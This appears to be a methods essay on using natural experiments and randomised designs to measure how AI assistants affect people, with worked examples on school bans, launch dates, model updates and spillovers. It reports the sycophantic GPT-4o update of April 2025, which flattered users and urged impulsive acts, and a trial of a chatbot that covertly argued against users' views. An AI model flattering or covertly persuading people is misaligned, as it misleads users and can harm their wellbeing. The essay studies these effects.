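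The bigger problem is that pupils usually change schools at the cut-off. A pupil who starts high school has new teachers and may have left most of her friends behind, which could change how often she asks for help even without AI. A researcher who ignored the change of school would wrongly attribute its effect to the ban.

Comparing the same two grades before the ban would help to correct for this. If the gap in how often pupils asked for help was just as large in earlier years, with grade 9 pupils asking less, the ban probably isn't responsible. The researcher would still have to assume that the gap would have stayed the same without the ban, which is a form of parallel trends. Schools that teach both grades on one site would provide another check, because their pupils can move to grade 9 without changing schools. Los Angeles could provide a third. Education Week reports that its schools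 announced a moratorium for all students, so a gap between grades 8 and 9 there could not come from different AI rules.

Pupils can also keep using assistants at home. Suppose they use them for five hours a week, including one hour at school, and after a ban they make up half of that hour in the evening. Their total use then falls by only 10%. The study would still help a school board decide whether to ban AI in classrooms, but it would provide little evidence of what happens when a child stops using AI altogether, and a finding of no effect wouldn't mean that assistants are harmless.

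### Launch dates

A launch date can serve as a cut-off in time. The researcher compares behaviour just before and just after the launch, with the date as the running variable. This design is usually much weaker than a cut-off in rank or age, but researchers can use it when everyone gets an assistant at once, because it doesn't require an untreated group or an exposure score.

The main difficulty is that people take time to start using something new. Suppose an extra 1% of the population starts using an assistant each week after its launch. The slope of use then changes on the launch date, but use doesn't jump. Average use over the first two weeks is only 1 percentage point higher than before the launch. Over the first 20 weeks it is 10 points higher, but many other things can happen in that time. The fall in posts on Stack Overflow, for example, took about five months to level off, and those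 months included Christmas, a new university term and layoffs at technology companies.

People on either side of a cut-off in rank or age live through the same events. When the cut-off is a launch date, the comparison is between the periods before and after it, so a holiday or a news story can look like an effect of the assistant. Adding more users doesn't help, because a public holiday can affect all of them on the same day. Ten million people followed for two weeks after a launch still provide only 14 days of evidence.

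The usual density test doesn't help either. Every day occurs exactly once, so the test can't show whether people put off work until a launch they knew about. Such a delay would make the assistant look useful even if it saved no time.

Researchers can check whether behaviour also jumped on the same date in earlier years, or in places without the assistant. If they subtract those jumps from their estimate, the study relies largely on the parallel trends assumption, as difference-in-differences does.

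A date works better as a cut-off when nobody has to decide to start using something. If a company replaces the model behind an assistant overnight, the assistant's regular users all get the new one the next day. Comparing what they do in the few days before and after the switch may be enough to detect a change, and little else will have had time to happen.

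## Can a change to the model show what its behaviour does to people?

An update to the model can show whether a flattering assistant affects people differently from a blunt one, because users have an assistant both before and after the update, but the assistant's behaviour changes. Rollouts, bans and eligibility rules only show what happens when people gain or lose an assistant.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

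On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

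Users didn't choose the new version, and OpenAI didn't announce it in advance, so the update could make a good natural experiment. The outcomes would have to be things people can change within three or four days, such as how many messages they send to ChatGPT, whether they come back the next day, how often they contact friends, or whether they send an angry email they had asked ChatGPT to check.

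The comparison group could be people who use another company's chatbot, or people who use GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface (API), where a program can stay on an older version. Developers are an unusual group, however, and other people can start using the API too. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, some users tried to keep using it through the API.

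Because the update came and went, researchers could compare the weekend of the update with the weekends on both sides. Suppose the share of users who return the next day is:

| | Weekend before | Weekend of the update | Weekend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 50% | 54% | 52% |
| Users of another chatbot | 40% | 41% | 40% |

ChatGPT's 54% is 3 points above the average of the weekends before and after. The other chatbot's 41% is 1 point above its average, so the estimated effect is 2 points. As with outages, averaging the periods on both sides removes any steady drift. Comparing with the other chatbot's users adjusts for Easter, which fell on the weekend before the update. If the flattery still affected people on the weekend after it ended, that weekend would be a poor baseline and the estimate would probably be too small.

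A period this short can't show whether flattery makes people lonely, dependent or deluded, because these effects may take weeks to build up. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some users' troubles lasted for months. They also report that the version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was also too sycophantic, so the study would compare a very flattering assistant with a fairly flattering one.

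Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no outside study that used this update as a natural experiment. OpenAI had already run a better test by giving the new version to a small number of users before the release. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. This is useful evidence that the new version increased use, but the test relied on ratings and usage, which can't show whether people were better off.

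### Updates that reach some accounts first

For about a day, while OpenAI was releasing the update, some users had the new version and others still had the old one. If the company chose the order at random, comparing the two groups would amount to a randomised trial. Only OpenAI has the records needed to make that comparison. A slower release would give the effects more time to appear.

On 14 September 2026, the French company Mistral began moving accounts to a new version of its assistant in phases. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, happened to be asking five chatbot set-ups the same questions twice a day, including how 40 actions by American presidents would affect the country. The new version reached Vasilyev's account on 27 September. The assistant's average confidence then fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, its scores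 became less extreme, and its comments on the presidents' actions became almost three times as long.

Someone whose account moved on the first day would have had a more cautious assistant for nearly two weeks longer than Vasilyev did. Researchers could test whether people who moved early became less sure of their own political opinions, provided that Mistral didn't move its keenest users first. Vasilyev studied only the chatbots' answers, but repeated questions of this kind measure how much the assistant's behaviour changed, which is the first stage of the analysis.

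They can also reveal problems with a comparison group. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 scored 8% of the actions as having no long-run effect at one setting and 14% at another, up from its usual share of less than 3%. Nothing in the interface showed the change. A study of Mistral's update that used Claude's users as the untreated group would have compared two assistants that had both changed.

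### Replika's removal of erotic role play

The most detailed study of a real update concerns Replika, an AI companion app. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role play for all users, and companions that used to flirt back began changing the subject. Adults outside Italy therefore lost the feature for a reason unrelated to their own state of mind.

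De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts | 25% | 38% |
| Posts that mention a refund | 0.10% (3 posts) | 3.30% (321 posts) |
| Posts with mental health terms | 0.13% (4 posts) | 0.65% (63 posts) |

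The update reached everyone, so the researchers used other periods as controls. The negative share barely changed during the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by about 4 percentage points around another Replika update in June 2023. So neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates is likely to explain the rise.

The evidence on mental health is thinner because it starts from four posts. The researchers read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, although 32 attributed one to changes in Replika. Some users believed that the update had harmed them, but we can't tell from the posts how common this was or how those users would have felt without the update.

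De Freitas and colleagues accept that the posts alone can't establish causation, and they ran experiments to support the evidence from the posts. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. The mourning they expected to feel averaged 8 on a 100-point scale if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it became cold and rejected them. An option to restore the old companion reduced the second figure to 39. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 with no change and 21 when the companion became better at understanding language. It reached 40 when the companion could also be in love with hundreds of other people.

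The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so the scenarios caused the differences in the answers. But participants were predicting their reactions to an imaginary update, and neither experiment measured their mental health. The experiments make it more plausible that Replika's users grieved, without showing how much or for how long.

### Who posts after an update?

Four times as many posts a day appeared after Replika's update, so the people posting in February were probably a different mix from those posting in January. A change in the mix can look like an effect on people's mental health. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, and the same 200 are depressed before and after an update. In an ordinary month 5% of members post, so 10 of the 500 people posting are depressed, or 2%. After the update, 60% of the depressed members post, because they relied on the app most, and so do 20% of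 the others. Now 120 of the 2,080 people posting are depressed, so the share has almost tripled to nearly 6% even though nobody's mental health has changed.

Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a newer study in which De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. One was to Replika, and the other was in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT ones. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, as did about 15% of the ChatGPT ones.

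Only the GPT-5 half of the newer study is new evidence, since the Replika half covers the same event as the earlier study. The two studies also start from different shares of negative posts for Replika, 25% in one and 13% in the other, which makes the rise twice as large in the newer study. The researchers may have selected or classified posts differently, in which case the size of the effect depends heavily on these choices.

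Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, found a similar rise of 10.3 points in negative posts after GPT-5. But the largest rise in their data, 16 points, followed the release of DeepSeek's R1, when few people can have been upset about losing an older version. Posts about DeepSeek jumped from 119 to 2,253, and many came from people who couldn't get the service to work. Sentiment can therefore change because new people start posting about a different problem.

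Posts can even mislead readers about how other users react. In OpenAI's test, the users who tried the April 2025 version liked it and came back more often, but the company's most vocal users hated it. Anyone who relied on the vocal users' posts would have concluded that flattery drives people away.

Chat logs avoid some of this problem because they record the same people over time, whether or not those people complain. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The way they wrote to GPT-3.5 had become stable, but the way they wrote to GPT-4 varied about as much as a beginner's. But these people chose to switch, so they may have been ready to experiment anyway. Logs from a compulsory update would be better evidence.

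### App reviews by version

Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, linked 210,840 Google Play reviews of the companion app Character AI to the version of the app available at the time. They called a version a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. Ratings often rose and fell between versions, and the falls tended to be larger.

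That threshold is about the size of the average change between versions, so a shock needn't be unusual, and it could also be noise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars and two versions have 50 reviews each, their averages will differ by more than 0.3 stars by chance about a third of the time.

The bigger difficulty is knowing what changed. In negative reviews, users complained about logins, adverts and crashes as well as content filters and worse conversation. A company can also replace the model on its own servers without releasing a new version of the app, in which case researchers can't tell from the version number how the chatbot behaves. Angry and sad language was only slightly more common in negative reviews of shock versions. Some reviewers mentioned addiction or loneliness, but Munira and Manikonda didn't follow individuals, so the study can't show that an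 update made anyone more addicted or lonely.

### Publicity

News of an update can change what people do even if the update itself doesn't. In April 2025, one user mocked the updated GPT-4o by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. If thousands of people did the same after reading that the model flattered users, their jokes would have increased the number of messages ChatGPT received. After Replika's update, forum moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines, which may have led more users to write about their mental health.

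OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance, so some people had formed an opinion before they tried it. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Lovers* that people with AI companions worked around updates by writing new instructions to restore the old personality or moving to another company's chatbot. OpenAI also soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). A comparison of people before and after GPT-5's release therefore includes some who had stopped using it.

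Unannounced changes are better for estimating how a model's behaviour affects people. Claude became more neutral for five days and its users had no obvious way to know, so any change in their behaviour would be hard to attribute to news of the change. Researchers can find such episodes only if somebody is already asking the chatbot the same questions every day.

### Many changes at once

Even a quiet update usually changes several traits together. The April update included fresher data, changes to memory and a new training signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. If people used ChatGPT more that weekend, better memory could be part of the reason.

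The same problem affects longer trends. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise around GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Their method allowed the trend's slope to change only on the dates of 12 major releases, so it would assign a change with another cause to one of those dates. OpenAI had also introduced ChatGPT's memory feature the month before. The researchers make no formal causal claim.

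Experiments can vary one trait at a time. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compares a model that always echoes users' beliefs with one that corrects their mistakes. This isolates sycophancy much better than a model update does, but the participants are doing an assigned task with an unfamiliar chatbot, while an update reaches people who are already asking their usual assistant about their own lives.

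OpenAI's emergency fix on the Sunday night may come closest to combining the two advantages. It changed the model's instructions but not its training, so the new memory and data should have stayed the same while the flattery decreased. Comparing users just before and after the fix would isolate the effect of sycophancy better than comparing them before and after the whole update. The comparison is limited, though, because the company began withdrawing the model the next day and the complaints were already public.

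Researchers could also study several updates together. They would score each version on traits such as flattery and accuracy, then estimate how much each trait matters:

*change in behaviour = β<sub>1</sub> × change in flattery + β<sub>2</sub> × change in accuracy + … + error*

Separating the effects of different traits requires more updates than traits, and the traits must not always change together. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Five updates would be just enough to separate the effects of four traits, but would leave almost no information for judging how uncertain the estimates were.

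## What if one person's assistant changes another person's behaviour?

If a flattering chatbot encourages someone to send an angry email, it also affects the recipient, who may use a different chatbot or none. A study with the sender in the treated group and the recipient in the control group would compare two people the chatbot had affected. This problem, called interference, threatens randomised trials as well as natural experiments.

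### How an assistant affects people who don't use it

People read what other people's assistants write. For example, visitors to Change.org who never used its drafting tool still decided whether to sign the petitions it drafted.

When a programmer uses Copilot to write more code, a colleague has to check it. AI may also affect colleagues' pay. In the theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), an employer who replaces some members of a team with AI may have to pay the others more.

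Friends and relatives pass on advice. A patient who asks a chatbot about her cough may tell her husband what it recommended, and he may then act as if he had asked it himself.

People can lose work to competitors who have an assistant. Suppose 100 equally good candidates apply for 20 jobs, and half of them have an assistant that improves their applications. Each half would have got about 10 jobs if nobody had the assistant, but the assisted half gets 13 and the other half gets 7.

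### What the comparison then measures

Let T be the average change in treated people and S the average change in controls, both relative to what they would have done if nobody had the assistant. S is the spillover on the controls. The researcher sees only the gap between the groups:

*estimate = T − S*

Suppose the assistant moves treated people by 5 points:

| Controls | T | S | Estimate | Average change if half the people are treated |
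|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Pulled along | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Pushed the other way | 5 | −2 | 7 | 1.5 |

In these examples, the estimate gets smaller as the assistant's effect on the whole group gets larger. Among the job applicants, the assisted half gets 6 more jobs than the other half, but the total number of jobs they get hasn't changed. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, call such effects diversionary because the treated gain at the expense of the untreated.

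A larger sample doesn't remove the error from spillover. Subtracting each group's past behaviour doesn't either, because the spillover starts when the treatment does. T also includes the effects treated people have on one another, so it can change as more people get access, even if the assistant stays the same.

### Treating whole communities

One remedy is to give the assistant to everyone in some towns or schools and nobody in others. Spillovers within a town or school then count as part of the effect, as they did when Facebook reached whole colleges at once. The result is useful to a government or a school board, but it can't separate the effect of a person's own use from the effect of other people's use.

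The method assumes that people using assistants in one community don't affect how people behave in another. That is reasonable for schools in distant towns, but less so for job markets and websites that people in different communities share.

It also costs precision, because people in the same community tend to resemble one another. If a study includes *n* people per community, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same one, the formulas of Baird and colleagues imply that the variance of the estimate is multiplied by:

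*1 + (n − 1)ρ*

With 100 communities of 100 people and a correlation of only 0.05 within communities, the variance of the estimate is about 6 times what it would be if the people were unrelated. The 10,000 people then provide about as much information as 1,700 unrelated people would. When there is only one control community, as with Australia in the Change.org study, adding more people to it hardly helps.

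### Varying the share treated

Researchers can learn more by drawing lots twice, first to decide what share of each community gets the treatment and then to decide who gets it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this with a programme that helped young, educated French people find work. They assigned each of 235 local labour markets a treatment share of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

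After eight months, unemployed people assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But the gains were temporary, and some of the jobs would otherwise have gone to job seekers outside the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit. A trial that compared only people in the same town would have made it look much more successful.

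A hypothetical example shows what the method could reveal about assistants. Suppose office workers normally ask colleagues for help 10 times a week:

| Share with an assistant | Requests by users | Requests by non-users | Gap | Change in the office average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | – | – |
| 25% | 7 | 9.5 | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| 75% | 5 | 7 | −2 | −4.5 |

Non-users ask for help less often as the assistant spreads, perhaps because asking has become unusual. The gap between users and non-users within each office shrinks slightly, even though the effect on the whole office quadruples.

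This method still assumes that nothing spills over between communities. Baird and colleagues also assume that average outcomes depend on how many people are treated, not on which ones. They calculate that the best way to measure how effects change with the share of people treated is to use two shares equally far from a half. These are about 15% and 85% if people in a community are no more alike than strangers, and further apart if they are more alike. But varying the share makes the basic comparison, between treated people and people in communities with no treatment, less precise.

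Researchers can detect a spillover by comparing untreated people in communities with different shares of treated people. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) provides tests that remain valid in small samples, which matters because few studies can recruit hundreds of communities. One version tests whether the spillover on any person exceeds a limit chosen in advance.

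If the share of colleagues who have an assistant is left to chance, it may not vary enough to reveal an effect. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Copilot's effects did not differ significantly between workers with more than 11.9% of their close colleagues licensed and those with less. But even in the upper group, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot, and the typical worker had two such colleagues. Two people with an assistant are unlikely to change how a team runs meetings, and the paper acknowledges that there may be too few licensed colleagues to detect a change in how teams work.

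### Controls near and far from treated people

When nobody has randomised the share, researchers can compare untreated people who are close to treated people with untreated people who are far away. The difference in behaviour between these two groups is an estimate of the spillover, and the distant group can serve as the control. Yanagizawa-Drott used a similar idea to find spillovers between Rwandan villages. With AI, "close" may mean working together rather than living nearby.

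*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares researchers whose papers show signs of AI-assisted writing with other researchers. Some in the comparison group had co-authors who used AI and may have adopted their working habits, which would make the estimated effect of AI too small. As a check, the study repeats the analysis without the comparison researchers who had such co-authors.

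This approach assumes that the distant controls are unaffected and would otherwise have behaved like the people they are compared with, and both assumptions are doubtful here. The study identifies AI use from telltale words. This method misses people who use AI without leaving such words, so some apparently distant controls will have co-authors who use it. People with no AI-using co-authors may also work in fields where AI is less useful. Removing the nearby controls therefore reduces the bias from co-authors' influence but may introduce bias from differences between fields, and it leaves fewer people to compare.

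### Whose treatment counts for whom?

Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, offer a more general method. The researcher defines a rule, called an exposure mapping, that sorts people into a few kinds of exposure based on their own treatment and the treatment of anyone the researcher assumes can affect them. A simple rule for an assistant might have four kinds: you and a friend have it, only you have it, only a friend has it, or neither of you has it.

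They applied a similar rule to a programme against conflict in American middle schools. The programme ran in 28 of 56 schools, chosen at random, and about half of the eligible students in those schools were randomly selected to take part. Students had already named the people they spent time with. The outcome was whether a student wore a wristband that showed support for the programme, which almost nobody did in the other schools:

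| Exposure in a school with the programme | Effect on wearing a wristband (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Student and a friend took part | +30 | 26 to 34 |
| Only the student took part | +31 | 3 to 58 |
| Only a friend took part | +15 | 10 to 21 |
| Neither took part | +6 | −7 to 18 |

Comparing participants with classmates who had a participating friend would give an effect of about 15 points, half the true one.

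The method also corrects for popularity. If a tenth of students get an assistant at random, a student with one friend has a 10% chance of having a friend with an assistant, and a student with ten friends has about a 65% chance. Simply comparing students who have such a friend with students who don't therefore partly compares popular students with unpopular ones. Aronow and Samii calculate each student's chance of each kind of exposure and give more weight to students whose exposure was unlikely.

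They tested this in a simulation that used real school friendships. They set the effect of having a treated friend at about half an after-school activity per student. The simple comparison overestimated it by 0.42 activities, while the weighted estimate was right on average. In a natural experiment, no researcher assigns the treatment, so researchers don't know these chances exactly and have to estimate them too.

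The main assumption is that the rule is right. If the rule counts only friends, then a student with one treated friend must behave the same whichever friend that is, and treated strangers must make no difference. An analysis that ignores interference also depends on a rule being right. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) points out that an ordinary trial can be seen as using a rule in which only a person's own treatment counts.

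Researchers can't fully check the rule with the data from their experiment, because an experiment shows how people behave under only one of the many possible ways of assigning the treatment. Gao, Harshaw and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* that, for any test of such a rule, the worst-case chance of rejecting a correct rule and the worst-case chance of accepting a wrong one add up to at least one, however many people take part. Rejecting the rule at random, without looking at the data, would do as well by this measure.

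A test can still be informative if the researcher assumes beforehand that some kinds of interference don't occur. Gao and colleagues describe a test that works when people either don't affect one another or respond to the averages of those they are connected to. But evidence from outside the experiment has to justify that assumption.

A rule that defines each person's exposure to other people's treatment helps little when each person's treatment affects everyone. If investors with an assistant change a share's price, every other investor faces the new price. Aronow and Samii's confidence intervals require each person's exposure to depend on a limited number of other people, which is more plausible for friendships than for a stock market.

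### Did the chatbot change how doctors treated other patients?

The hospital trial in *Directional AI Advice* randomized twice to look for spillovers through doctors. In June 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 179 doctors at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, to an exposed group of 117 and an unexposed group of 62. They gave chatbot access to a random half of the patients who booked online with exposed doctors, and to none of those who booked with unexposed doctors.

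The chatbot usually warned patients about medicines but recommended diagnostic tests freely. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from an average of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from an average of 23%. If doctors had responded by treating all their patients this way, the control group's care would have changed too, and these estimates would be too small.

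To check, the researchers looked at patients without access to the chatbot and compared those who saw exposed doctors with those who saw unexposed doctors. They found no significant difference in prescriptions, tests or return visits. In each group, between 21% and 22% of visits included a test, compared with 24.7% among patients offered the chatbot. After the trial, the two groups of doctors also treated their patients alike, so there was no sign of a lasting change in practice.

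This is good evidence that a little exposure didn't change the doctors much, but they had few chances to learn from the chatbot. Most patients with access didn't use it, so only about 9% of exposed doctors' online bookings came after a patient had used the chatbot. About a third of all outpatients walked in without booking, so the share among all outpatients was nearer 6%. A doctor might react differently if half her patients arrived with warnings about antibiotics, and the paper limits its conclusion to the level of exposure in the trial.

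Unexposed doctors could also have learned from exposed colleagues, which would have hidden a spillover. The researchers think this is unlikely because doctors saw patients in separate rooms and the unexposed doctors' prescribing stayed stable. This learning could have hidden the spillover completely only if doctors learned about as much from colleagues as from their own patients, which seems implausible.

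The trial tested only whether effects spread through doctors, so it couldn't detect advice that patients passed on to relatives. The researchers also randomised appointments rather than patients, so the same person could be in the treatment group at one visit and the control group at the next, and the earlier visit could affect the later result. When they analysed only each patient's first visit, the effects on overall prescribing and testing remained.

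Patients may have remembered the advice for longer than their doctors did. Between October and December, well after their access had ended, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 points more likely to have a test when they visited the hospital. This result is only marginally significant, but it suggests that former users may make poor controls in later studies.

### Who reviews the extra code?

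There is some evidence of a spillover in open-source software, where anyone can propose a change but trusted developers decide whether to accept it. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) study Copilot's first release, in June 2021, in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, a newer version of their research on code review. Only selected programmers had access, and GitHub officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript but not C or Java.

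The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects in supported languages with 1,095 in unsupported ones, from a year before the release to a year after. They also followed 1,699 people who contributed to these projects. They couldn't see who used Copilot, so the results are effects of its availability:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added to a project | +17.7% |
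| Revisions after a proposal, for the same number of proposals | +2.4% |
| Code changes by the least active quarter of contributors | +43.5% |
| Code changes by the most active quarter | −19% |
| Reviews by the most active quarter | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people submit more code, that this code needed more correction, and that experienced developers had to spend time reviewing it instead of writing their own. If so, Copilot could reduce the output of a developer who never used it. A study that measured only how much code Copilot users wrote would miss this reduction.

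The extra reviews seem too few to explain the whole fall in experienced developers' output. Xu and colleagues calculate that each experienced developer did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer code changes. To explain the whole fall, each extra review would have had to displace about 16 code changes. Some reviews take days, but it is hard to believe that the average one takes as long as 16 code changes.

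Xu and colleagues ranked developers by how many code changes they made before Copilot, so part of the contrast between experienced and inexperienced developers may also be a return to normal, as with Alibaba's lowest-rated agents. They say they analysed each group separately, which could correct for this, but their published equation gives all groups the same time trend.

Copilot may have affected the control group as well. The study selected people who had worked on more than three of the projects, and many developers know several languages. If experienced developers left Java projects to review Python code, the Java projects would have lost output, and the comparison would exaggerate how much Copilot raised output. But if some developers counted as Java programmers also reviewed AI-written Python, the comparison would understate the increase in reviews.

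The increase in revisions is better supported because estimating it doesn't require ranking people. The increase is small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 4.4%, but it grew over time. It suggests that Copilot created some extra work for reviewers, but it doesn't establish that this work caused experienced developers to write a fifth less code.

### When no untreated group remains

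The Copilot comparison works only for a limited period. After the public release in June 2022, GitHub gradually added support for more languages, including C and Java, so the control group got the treatment too. It is also hard to find a control group that doesn't already use AI. The Sichuan hospital serves a mostly rural population, which the researchers expected to use little AI, but its unexposed doctors guessed that 16.2% of their patients had used AI tools before their appointments.

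People who refuse to use AI don't solve the problem. They read emails that assistants wrote, compete with applicants who have one, and have friends who now ask a chatbot for advice instead of asking them. Write Y(own use, other people's use) for a person's average outcome. Once nearly everyone else uses an assistant, comparing users with non-users can at best estimate:

*Y(uses it, others use it) − Y(doesn't, others use it)*

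The effect of assistants on society as a whole is a different quantity:

*Y(uses it, others use it) − Y(doesn't, nobody uses it)*

There is no longer a group that shows how people behave when neither they nor their friends use AI assistants. So the trial by Zhao and colleagues, which paid people to stop using AI for two weeks, estimated what happens when one person stops and most of her friends keep using it. If assistants have made people less willing to ask one another for help, someone who stops alone may find that her friends are out of the habit too. A trial with a million participants scattered across the country would have the same limitation.

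The first quantity can be misleading, as it can be with vaccines. Baird and colleagues point out that when most people are vaccinated, the unvaccinated are protected too, so being vaccinated makes little difference to any one person. Someone who compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people in a well-vaccinated town might conclude that the vaccine hardly worked, even though it had nearly eliminated the disease.

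Comparisons between people therefore can't establish whether assistants have made society lonelier, lowered pay across a whole profession or weakened the habit of asking colleagues for help. Researchers can compare the present with the years before ChatGPT, but they have to separate the effect of assistants from every other change since then, including the after-effects of the pandemic.

Researchers can still compare places where more and fewer people use AI. This shows what happens as use rises from, say, 75% to 95%, but estimating what would happen with no use requires an assumption about how use and behaviour are related at lower levels. Suppose office workers made 10 requests for help a week before assistants existed, make 5.5 where 75% of them have one, and make 5.3 where 95% do. A researcher who saw only the last two figures and drew a straight line through them would estimate 6.25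 requests with no assistants. They would conclude that assistants reduced requests by 0.75 a week at 75% use, when the actual reduction was 4.5.

Questions about what to do next are easier to answer because they don't require a comparison group that has never been exposed to AI. A company could give everyone in some towns a blunter version of its assistant and keep the old one in others. Comparing the towns would show how the change affects people, including those who never use the assistant, as long as the version used in one town has little effect on people in another.

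## How small an effect could be detected, and who has the data?

Comparing towns that have different versions of an assistant can reveal an effect only if it is large enough to distinguish from chance. The smallest detectable effect depends mainly on how many people or towns the study includes and how much the event changes what people use. A recent experiment on political opinions provides a small effect and a large one to use in planning such a study.

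*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and the other two had an ordinary chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change each person's mind. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

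### How a weak first stage hides an effect

In a natural experiment, only some people change what they use because of the event. Suppose a release raises the share of people who use a persuasive chatbot by 6 percentage points, about as much as free access raised Copilot use near GitHub's cut-off. If the people who use the chatbot only because of the release react as the trial's participants did, the average effect of access is 0.06 × 1 = 0.06 points for covert persuasion and 0.06 × 21 = 1.26 points for open persuasion.

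The number of people needed in each group to detect such an effect is:

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ (πβ)²*

Here p is the share of people who answer yes, π is the first stage and β is the effect of use, all written as proportions. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If opinion is evenly split, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the formula simplifies to about 3.92 ÷ (πβ)².

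| First stage | People per group to detect a 1-point effect of use | People per group to detect a 21-point effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 39,000 | 90 |
| 60 points | 109,000 | 250 |
| 20 points | 980,000 | 2,200 |
| 6 points | 11 million | 25,000 |
| 2 points | 98 million | 220,000 |

Because the formula squares the first stage, halving the first stage quadruples the number of people needed. With a first stage of 6 points, a survey of 50,000 people could detect open persuasion. Detecting covert persuasion would take 22 million people, which is too many for a survey but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

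Effects that fade are even harder to detect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with AI moved people's opinions by 12.9 points immediately afterwards, but by only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. With a first stage of 6 points, a study would need about 66,000 people per group to detect the immediate effect and about 3 million per group to detect the later one.

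Researchers can reduce the sample size they need by studying a group whose use changed a lot. If the release raised use by 18 points among students, a study of students would need only a ninth as many people. But they must choose the group using information from before the release, since picking people who turned out to be heavy users would bring back selection bias.

Knowing each person's earlier opinion also reduces the required sample size. Controlling for earlier answers multiplies it by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between earlier and later answers. A correlation of 0.8 would cut 11 million to about 4 million. Researchers would need the earlier answers anyway to study a chatbot like the covert one, which argued against whatever people already thought. Such a chatbot would push supporters and opponents of a policy in opposite directions, so average opinion might not move at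 all.

### When whole regions get the assistant

These figures assume that the event reaches people individually. If it reaches whole regions, each region's opinion will also drift for local reasons, such as a factory closure. Let *k* be the number of regions in each group, *m* the number of people surveyed in each region, *v* the variance between people in the same region, and *s* the standard deviation of the regions' drift. The standard error of the effect of access is about:

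*√[(2 ÷ k) × (s² + v ÷ m)]*

A bigger survey shrinks v ÷ m towards zero but does not change s². The smallest effect that the study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 times the standard error, or a little more when there are few regions.

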